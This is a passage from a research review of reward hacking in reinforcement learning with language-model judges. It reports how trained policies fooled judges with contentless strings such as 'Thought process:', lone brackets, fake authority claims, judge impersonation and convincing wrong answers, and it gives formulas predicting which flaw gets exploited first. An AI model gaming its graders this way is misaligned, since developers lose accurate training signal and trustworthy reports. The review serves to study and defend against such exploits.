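The gap was much smaller where the policy was usually right. When Zhou let the Qwen policies reason before answering, their accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the policy started at 89% accuracy, and the judge's pass rate ended 4 points below the policy's accuracy.

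The gap can be small because the policy makes few errors, even if the judge accepts most of them. In one of the reasoning runs, the policy began with 84% accuracy and the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers. The run ended with a gap of 9 points, close to what the formula gives for that acceptance rate. TruthfulQA is a cleaner negative result because the pass rate there ended below accuracy.

The risk of reward exploitation depends on how accurate the policy is on its training questions, so even a hard benchmark can be safe for a strong enough model. But the problems at the edge of a policy's ability, where training is most useful, are also the most vulnerable to exploitation.

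### Runs in which accuracy rose

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, also known as RLSR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the best judging prompt, the policy improved by about 20% over its starting point, the same gain as when a program checked the arithmetic.

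That was the fourth prompt Simonds and colleagues tried. The policy learned to exploit the other three, and its true performance suffered. They could tell which prompt was safe because they had the checking program. A developer who needs a judge with no reference usually won't have such a program.

They also trained the model on calculus integration problems it had generated itself. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, which they report as an 8% improvement over the base model. On a 20-question exam, that is a difference of fewer than two questions. A DeepSeek-distilled version of Qwen improved more with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. Its score rose from 50% to 67% and was still rising when they stopped training, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. As a judge, GPT-4o also depended less on the exact prompt and was harder to exploit.

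These tasks suit a judge with no reference because a Countdown answer can be checked with one calculation and an integral by differentiating it, which is usually easier than finding it. The judge saw only the policy's final answer, so the policy couldn't use a persuasive explanation to get a wrong answer accepted. In a simpler integration test, the judge accepted only about 10% of wrong answers, and the policy kept improving even as that rate gradually rose. In Zhou's experiment, the judge accepted 65%. Both results are believable, since the judges started with very different false-positive rates.

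Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw both outcomes on the same questions as Zhou. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K and let it write out its reasoning. The reward was the log-probability that the model, acting as its own judge, would answer "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the true answers. When they kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The model had begun to pad its answers with empty assurances that its conclusion was the only logical one.

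Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, which is consistent with the shared-signal argument. Giving the judge the true answer for 10% of the training questions prevented the collapse, and even 1% left only a slight decline.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few references had such a large effect because the known answers keep the judge's standard of correctness stable, but they didn't test this explanation. The form of the reward may also have helped. When the reference shows that an answer is wrong, the judge can assign "Yes" a probability close to zero, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty. A judge that returned only 0 or 1 might need many more references to get the same effect.

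Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same rise and fall with larger models and harder problems. They mainly study debate between models, but their baseline is ordinary training against a judge with no reference answer. The policy was a model at about the level of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could reason at length and was instructed to ignore persuasive language. The reward was the average of eight of its verdicts.

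On competition-style maths, the policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own 67% and peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer checker. After the peak, the policy's accuracy fell while its reward kept growing. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its responses contained text that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater, and later nearly all did. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it examined the solutions less closely.

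A developer could in principle stop training when accuracy peaks and keep the gain. But the reward doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall, so finding the peak requires checking the model's answers against known correct ones. Without those, the developer can't tell when to stop.

### How much a better judge helps

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, and the policy exploited it faster. This might be because the judge was worse, or because the gap in ability between the policy and the judge was wider. The experiment can't separate these explanations because changing only the judge changes both.

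Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by varying the policy as well. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. The experiment used eight frozen judges in twelve policy–judge pairings, each run two to four times. The judge saw the problem and the solution and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No".

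Wang measured each judge's skill before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the 0.5B policy, which began with an accuracy of 33%:

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
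|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

No pairing gained more than 4 points of accuracy on the test questions, and with the weakest judges the policy lost most of its accuracy. By the end of training, the OLMo-2-1B judge accepted about 100% of the policy's answers, but only 2% were correct, a gap of about 98 points. The ceiling on that gap, calculated from the policy's starting accuracy, would have been 67 points. Zhou's bound can therefore forecast the maximum gap only when training doesn't make the policy less accurate.

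The answers that exploited the judge were mostly ordinary wrong solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge still gave the answer a high score.

Wang also trained both policies with an answer checker, which based the reward on the true answers. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges had limited its improvement. The 0.5B policy still showed no clear gain, so the judges can explain its earlier decline but not its failure to improve. The experiment doesn't show how much a reference would have helped the judges, because none of them had one.

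In 11 of the 12 pairings, the policy's accuracy on its training questions rose, in one case from 51% to 74%. Those answers were sampled at random, which sometimes picks words to which the policy assigns low probability. When Wang had four of these policies give their most likely answer instead, accuracy had barely changed from before training. Training had mostly made them give the answers that were already most likely more often. Training with the true answers as the reward had the same effect early on. Some of the early rise that Rentschler and Roberts report may have the same cause, since they also sampled at random.

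To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang calculated a "fooled fraction":

fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − starting rate) ÷ (1 − starting rate)

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge is as good as it was at the start and 1 if it accepts every wrong answer. Averaged over steps 101 to 150, it tended to be lower for judges with a higher AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings. Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less. Across families, however, size was a poor predictor. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo.

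The evidence is less clear on what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. Two comparisons count against the idea that a judge lasts longer when it has a larger lead over the policy. In one, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge. With only twelve pairings, though, the statistics can't rule the idea out. The experiment also provides little evidence about policies that are much stronger than their judges, because the one judge smaller than its policy solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%.

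Zhou concludes that a judge's independence from the answer it is shown matters more than its capability. Wang's results suggest that capability still matters a lot, at least among small judges that don't reason. The two findings are compatible, because even the best of Wang's judges ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

The capability that matters is also specific to the task. Gozel reran the range-merging search with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, as the judge. Only 4 of 96 programs scored well but failed, compared with 90 and 93 with Opus. When the models were asked to write the program themselves, Haiku got it right in three out of three attempts and Opus in one out of three. Opus had made the same error about the task as the programs it scored highly.

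## Can a judge that holds the reference answer still be fooled?

A judge that holds the reference answer can still be fooled. Several widely used judges accept responses that contain no answer, even with the right answer in the prompt, and in some training runs the policy learned to write almost nothing but such responses. Other judges almost never make this mistake. The difference seems to come mostly from how developers trained and prompted the judges. A judge's size and its accuracy on ordinary responses are poor predictors of how easily it is fooled.

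### Responses with nothing in them

Zhao and colleagues tried their ten contentless responses, such as "Thought process:", on judges that had the reference answer. The judge received the question, the reference and one of these responses in place of the policy's solution. The questions came from five test sets. Three were maths: grade-school problems (GSM8K), high-school problems (MATH) and past papers of the AIME, an American competition. The other two covered a mix of subjects.

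General-purpose models all had the same prompt. They had to reply YES if the solution's final answer matched the reference, and NO if it didn't or if the solution was unclear or incomplete. Fine-tuned judges used their own default prompts. The right verdict was always NO.

The table shows each judge's accuracy on the ordinary responses in *VerifyBench* and the share of contentless responses it accepted. The average covers all ten strings and all five test sets, and the last column gives the highest rate for any one string on any one set.

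| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses (%) | Contentless responses accepted, average (%) | Contentless responses accepted, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 80 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned) | 80 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
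| General-Verifier (fine-tuned) | 68 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned) | 95 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The judges in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* are Qwen2.5-72B, which is prompted, and Multi-sub RM, which is fine-tuned. Their accuracy differs by less than a point, but Qwen accepted 67% of the contentless responses and Multi-sub RM about 1%. A judge can evidently do well on real attempts at an answer and still accept responses that make no attempt.

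The averages also make some judges look safer than they are, because a policy needs only one string that works to exploit a judge. General-Verifier rejected eight of the ten strings more than 90% of the time on every test set, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the AIME problems.

### Why the largest judges did badly

Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The smallest model accepted the fewest contentless responses, but its verdicts on real responses barely agreed with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.10), so it was useless as a judge. The 1.5B and 3B models accepted far more contentless responses. The 7B and 14B models had low false-positive rates and agreed well with GPT-4o, but the false-positive rate rose again at 32B and 72B.

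Their tentative explanation is that models of different sizes judge answers differently. The smallest model compares the texts literally and rejects nearly everything. The next two accept anything loosely similar, and the middle sizes compare the answers properly. The largest may solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the candidate answer. Such a judge will find a match whenever it solves the question correctly, whatever the policy wrote. Zhao and colleagues occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

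To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K, from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 54% to 0% on AIME.

I doubt that this explanation covers every judge. If judges were comparing the reference with their own solutions, they should accept more contentless responses on easy problems than on hard ones. Qwen2.5-72B did, but Claude 4 did the opposite, accepting 5% on GSM8K and 28% on AIME. Llama-3-70B accepted between 83% and 89% on all three maths sets, and it is very unlikely to have solved most of the AIME problems before giving a one-word verdict.

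Leaving out the question is still an easy precaution in maths, where the reference is usually enough to grade by. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning, one of the mixed-subject sets, where Qwen2.5-72B accepted 50% of the contentless responses, down from 62%. Many free-form answers also make no sense without the question.

Asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%.

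### The run that collapsed

In the training run that prompted these tests, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and a reference answer for every question. The policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

The trained policy then responded to 5,000 new questions. It wrote only "Thought Process:" for 94% of them and a similar opening line for most of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

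This was a single run with one policy and one judge, so it can't show how common such collapses are. It does show that a reference doesn't rule them out, because the policy learned to stop answering even though the judge had the right answer every time.

### Answer checkers make the opposite mistake

An answer checker would have rejected all of those replies, because they contain no final answer to compare with the reference. But it also rejects many correct responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using 8,000 responses to questions from four maths training sets. GPT-4o labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample (a kappa of 0.93).

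When three popular checkers graded responses from one of the stronger models, about 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were right. But the checkers also rejected between 5% and 22% of the right answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. On general science questions, where answers come in many more forms, the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the right answers.

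*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same imbalance on *VerifyBench*. The checker Math-Verify accepted 345 correct responses and 15 incorrect ones, but it missed another 204 correct ones.

Huang and colleagues found that checkers rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. A developer who relies on a checker therefore loses more of the training signal as the policy starts to solve harder problems, which is the practical reason to use a judge.

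### A more accurate judge that gave a worse reward

Huang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers by having a judge regrade every response the checker rejected. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO.

Their first judge was a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 examples of grading that agreed with GPT-4o, and called the result R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. On responses that the checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers the judge recovered from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were right from 68% to 73%.

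It performed worse when used as a reward. The table gives the policy's best score in each run. The two maths columns are averages over six tests, and the science column is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Grader | Trained on DeepScaleR (maths) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (maths) | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
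| Answer checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker + untrained judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Checker + General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Checker + R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped after about 450 steps, while the gold check, GPT-4o's verdict on a sample of responses, later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single punctuation mark or a long string of random characters. Reward and the gold check also diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions. In the science run, even the policy's best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model.

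These are best scores, so they understate the damage. A developer who watched only the reward would have kept training past the best checkpoint.

The checker in front of the judge gave no protection. It rejected the contentless responses, but every response it rejects goes to the judge, whose acceptance is enough to earn the reward. This design recovers right answers that the checker misses, but it also accepts the judge's false positives.

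General-Verifier is also a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning, yet Huang and colleagues report no exploitation in its runs. The untrained judge also resisted exploitation. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge exploitable, but a gain in accuracy on fixed responses doesn't guarantee a better reward.

### Generative and discriminative judges

After the failed runs, Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of misleading response, including symbols, gibberish and bare assertions that the answer is correct. They paired these responses with 471 maths problems and counted how often each judge accepted them.

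R1-Distill-Verifier accepted 18.8% on average, compared with 12.3% for the model it was made from. General-Verifier accepted 7.7%. Two versions of a judge called xVerify did far better, at 0.1% and 0.4%. The smaller version has only half a billion parameters.

Huang and colleagues class xVerify as discriminative and the others as generative. They call a judge discriminative if it gives its verdict directly, without reasoning in writing first, whereas some other papers reserve the term for models that output a score. They suggest that a direct verdict helps because written reasoning gives the policy's text more chances to mislead the judge, and because training only on right-or-wrong verdicts may teach the judge to ignore irrelevant features of a response.

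The second reason looks stronger to me. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also had to give a one-word verdict, and they accepted most of the contentless responses, so skipping the reasoning can't be enough by itself. Multi-sub RM, which gave one-word verdicts but had been trained on 160,000 graded examples, accepted about 1%.

The larger xVerify also resisted exploitation during training. Huang and colleagues ran it after the checker on DeepScaleR, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every reported step. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose to 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best of the earlier DeepScaleR runs. This is good evidence, but it comes from one run of about 550 steps, and the fine-tuned generative judge had also looked fine for its first 450 steps.

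A discriminative design doesn't guarantee resistance to exploitation either. Hong and colleagues built a judge that reads the question, the reference and the response and returns a single score. They worried that a policy would learn to exploit a fixed judge, so they kept training the judge alongside the policy. At each step, the judge learned to give a response that the answer checker had accepted a higher score than an altered version with a wrong answer. They report that this reduced reward hacking and gave better results than a fixed judge.

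### Two studies that seem to disagree

Qwen2.5-72B accepted 67% of the contentless responses in Zhao and colleagues' study but only 1.2% of the misleading ones in Huang and colleagues' study. The responses differed, but the difference in prompts probably matters more. Huang and colleagues didn't show the question to judges without special training, at least in their accuracy tests. When Zhao and colleagues also left the question out, the model's acceptance rate on maths fell to between 0% and 3%.

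This also weakens one of the comparisons in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The fine-tuned judges did get the question, so some of the rise from 12.3% to 18.8% may come from the prompt rather than fine-tuning. The prompt difference can't explain xVerify's low rates, since xVerify also got the question.

Most of these judges are now old, and newer ones can be much harder to fool in this way. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 contentless strings on the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which accepted essentially one.

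### Why the reference doesn't protect the judge by itself

An answer checker is a program that only compares the final answer with the reference. A judge model predicts a verdict from the question, the reference and the policy's text together. It is instructed to compare the answer with the reference, but its verdict need not depend on that comparison. The policy writes part of the judge's input, so it can learn during training to produce text that shifts the verdict without supplying an answer.

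In one of the exploited verdicts, having the reference helped the judge make a mistake. The question was a sum of three fractions, the reference was 0.3, and the policy answered with only an opening curly bracket. Curly brackets can enclose a set in mathematics, and R1-Distill-Verifier took the response to be the set containing 0.3, a number it got from the reference. It then reasoned that a set with one number is equivalent to that number, and accepted the response.

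Judges also mix the reference with their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade by the new reference. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected responses that matched the new reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 49 points in its ordinary form and 14 in its reasoning form.

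This problem may not be going away. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o similarly tended to rely on its own knowledge in a small set of hand-checked verdicts, and warns that this tendency may get worse in stronger models. But that warning is based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, not on its grading.

These tests also exaggerate the danger to training, because the reference there is normally right and the conflict that matters is one where the judge is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* tests a version of this case with questions the judge had answered incorrectly. The judge graded about as accurately when given the true reference as when given its own wrong answer as the reference. So judges seem to follow a reference fairly well when it corrects their mistakes, and less well when it contradicts a fact they have learned well.

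### Training a judge to reject empty responses

Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the flaw. They took 20,000 questions from Multi-sub RM's training data, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. That sentence usually contains a plan, such as finding the median of some donations, but no result. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They call the resulting judges Master-RM.

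The 7B version accepted 0.1% of the contentless responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32B version accepted 0.8% and 5.4%. None of the ten test strings was in the training data, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. They also hadn't simply become stricter, since the 7B judge was about level with Multi-sub RM in both its accuracy on *VerifyBench* (94%) and its agreement with human graders.

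The fragments did only part of the work, though. Multi-sub RM has the same base model and the same 160,000 examples without the fragments, so the three judges form a natural sequence. The average rate was 12.6% for plain Qwen2.5-7B, 1.1% for Multi-sub RM and 0.1% for Master-RM, and the worst case went from 31.0% to 11.5% to 2.9%. Most of the drop came before Zhao and colleagues added any fragments. (Plain Qwen had a different prompt, which may account for some of that first drop.)

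Master-RM was tested only offline, as Gupta and Joshi point out, and not as the reward in a training run. We therefore don't know how well it would resist strings that a policy discovers during training. Gupta and Joshi's survey found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training.

There is some evidence that hardening carries over to training. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report that none of 20 training runs on two maths datasets collapsed with a hardened judge, whereas eight collapsed with the original judge.

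### Empty responses and convincing mistakes

An empty response is an extreme failure, but it is easy to detect and block. Anyone who reads a few of the policy's outputs will notice it, and a program that tracks their length will detect it. On questions with a short final answer, a developer can check each response before it reaches the judge and give zero reward if it doesn't contain a number or expression of the expected kind.

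The convincing wrong answers that Zhou's policy learned to write are harder to detect because they look like ordinary solutions and contain a final answer of the right kind. A filter for malformed responses would let them through, and a person would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states that if the grader's verdicts are the only feedback on correctness, even a complete training record can't show which accepted responses are wrong. A developer can still tell that "Thought process:" is wrong by using outside knowledge, since those words can't be the answer to any maths question. To tell that a ticket price of £40 is wrong, the developer would need to know the right price.

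The reference and the filter each catch a problem the other misses. The reference helps the judge spot wrong answers that look right, and the filter removes responses that contain nothing to compare with the reference.

Empty responses may also spread faster once a policy finds them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training with programs as graders amplified exploits that worked on many questions and suppressed those that worked on only a few. "Thought process:" is the same string whatever the question, so each success makes it more likely on all questions. A particular arithmetic slip helps only on problems where it leads to a believable result, although a persuasive writing style could spread as empty responses do. If the finding also holds for judges, it would help explain how one phrase came to make up 94% of a policy's output.

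The filter works least well on the tasks where developers most need a judge. If every valid answer is a number, a program can detect responses that don't contain a number, but an answer checker could then do much of the grading too. On free-form science questions, a right answer may be a phrase or a paragraph, and no simple rule separates a short answer from an empty one. Qwen2.5-72B accepted about half of the contentless responses on NaturalReasoning even without seeing the question, so on such tasks the judge itself must be able to reject them.

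## Which of a judge's flaws does a model in training find?

A probe can reveal a flaw that the policy doesn't exploit, as with the untrained judge in Huang and colleagues' study. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the judge accepts each kind of response and how often the policy writes it, to predict before training which flaw the policy would exploit first.

### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues call their measure exposure:

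exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewards it earns in one step at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. In 2% of them, it claims that its answer is correct without giving one, and the judge accepts 60% of these. This pattern earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. If the policy writes only "Thought process:" in another 1% and the judge accepts 90% of those, that pattern earns about 2.3. The judge accepts the second pattern more often, but the first has higher exposure, so the policy should exploit the first one sooner.

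### Testing the prediction

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. All seven judges had the reference answer. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 kinds of response with no real answer, such as a lone curly bracket, random characters or a fake system message.

Such responses made up only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 samples, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern filled 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so each judge scored the same pattern at three different frequencies.

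The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, 33 with a seeded policy and three without. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of test responses that both showed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

The policy exploited its judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by its starting frequency. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest starting frequency in only 2, and in 5 runs it was highest on neither.

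Those 12 runs started from only three seeded policies, so they are not fully independent. Six further runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a stricter test. Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns in each, chosen so that exposure ranked them differently from one of its two factors. In one run, the policy made false claims of authority in 2.1% of responses, and the judge accepted 61% of them. It wrote empty explanations in 0.6%, and the judge accepted 90%. Exposure was 3.3 for the false claims and 1.4 for the empty explanations, and the policy exploited the false claims first. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

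In four other runs, a program blocked one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs that blocked the pattern the model had originally exploited, it began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later. Patching a judge's flaws one at a time may therefore help very little.

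Exposure also gave a rough forecast of when exploitation would begin:

steps until exploitation ≈ 280 ÷ exposure

The two patterns in the worked example would take about 90 and 120 steps. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation came after only about two-thirds of the predicted time.

The forecast covers only the first exploit. Exposure matters most at the start, but the judge's leniency matters more later, because once one exploit fills most of a group, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often. In all six runs with a later exploit, the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. In one run, the curly bracket took hold by step 40 and "Thought process:" by step 50, and "Thought process:" had replaced the bracket by step 300.

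### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues used a hard set of problems, each of which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, each of which it had solved five to seven times. All 12 runs in which the policy exploited the judge used hard problems. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge in seven of the hard-set runs and none of the easy-set runs.

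GRPO's group comparison explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response gets

advantage = √(7(1 − q) ÷ 8q)

An exploit that is the only accepted response in its group of eight gets an advantage of about +2.47. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted response gets +0.54. (The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation, which the train-ticket example did not.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, so each accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard problems.

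Because rejected exploits get a negative advantage, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. A pattern with a 60% acceptance rate is well above the average on hard problems but slightly below it on easy ones. Some patterns on the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4 and didn't spread. A score that also accounted for the average acceptance rate separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (AUC 0.993 against 0.974).

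The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

A model can also learn to exploit a flaw quickly when the task is easy. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a small Llama model to write short texts under a set of rules, with a hidden reward for the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 when they were trivial, and after 58 to 77 when the model could steadily improve at the task.

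The two results probably differ because the rewards worked differently. "Silver" earned extra reward on top of a perfect score, so it could still increase the policy's reward after the policy had mastered the task. Lyu and colleagues' judges gave every accepted response the same reward, so an exploit could never earn more than a right answer.

### How much the judges differed

The table shows the four judges that Lyu and colleagues tested most fully. The accuracy figures come from ordinary responses by the policy, half of them right and half wrong.

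| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Contentless responses accepted | Exploited runs on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 98.5 | No pattern above 0.4% | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3 | Curly bracket 13%, "Thought process:" 37% | 1 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9 | Curly bracket 63%, "Thought process:" 61% | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 96.7 | Empty explanation 90%, false authority 61% | 3 of 3 |

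R1-Distill-Verifier, the fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek judge, was again more accurate than the original, but the policy exploited it more often. Both judges were used with the same seeded policies, but only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, which may explain part of the difference.

Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's low accuracy poorly predicted whether it would be exploited, with an AUC of 0.379, worse than guessing. xVerify again rejected almost every response with no content, and no policy exploited it.

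The policy exploited the other three judges, General-Verifier, Qwen2.5-7B and the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in five of nine runs. Leaving out the question doesn't reliably protect a judge. Without the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, and Qwen3.6 accepted the curly bracket on 85%. Qwen3.6 rejected nearly everything else, but a policy that wrote the bracket in 4% of its responses would still earn almost nine rewards per step.

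Lyu and colleagues also audited Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. They didn't train against it, because even the highest seeded dose would have produced less than 0.2 rewards per step.

A reference also seems to reduce how often the policy encounters a judge's flaws. When given one, most of these judges rejected nearly all ordinary wrong answers, so their worst flaws involved responses the policy rarely wrote. In Zhou's main experiment, where the judge had no reference, about half of the policy's initial responses were wrong answers that the judge accepted. At 256 responses per step, that would be about 130 rewarded mistakes without any seeding.

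### Errors the policy can and cannot trigger

Exposure says which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first, but not how much damage follows. Egashira and colleagues studied the damage by planting errors in an otherwise correct arithmetic checker. These are the percentages of new problems that each policy solved on the first attempt after training:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
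| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a measure called conditional advantage. They graded a sample of responses with a correct checker, calculated each response's advantage, and averaged it over the responses that contained the trigger. A positive value means such responses tend to be right. Rewarding "Certainly" mostly reinforced sound working that happened to open with that word, while rewarding "python" reinforced the imitation code described earlier.

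They then trained OLMo3-7B with 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial responses and had a negative conditional advantage. The policy ended up repeating its instructions, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "To the result" was about as common but had a positive conditional advantage, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" was rarer, at 5.9%, and had a negative advantage. The policy stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy, about the same as with a correct checker.

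Exposure doesn't easily explain that last result. At 256 responses per step, "let me verify" would have appeared in about 15 accepted responses, while some of Lyu and colleagues' patterns took over with about two. One possible reason is that the arithmetic policy soon got most answers right, so the phrase gave it little advantage, as on the easy problems. The phrase also accompanied real attempts at the answer, whereas the seeded patterns replaced them. Neither study tested these explanations.

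Models in training could not reliably exploit some flaws. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the planted flaw had no effect on it. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers if the response's length fell within a set range. The policies had trouble targeting most ranges, and the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%. It was higher when the range was around 300 tokens, close to the length that policies reached with a correct checker.

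A flaw can also be too unreliable for a policy to learn to exploit. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policy did not use the trigger and learned arithmetic almost normally.

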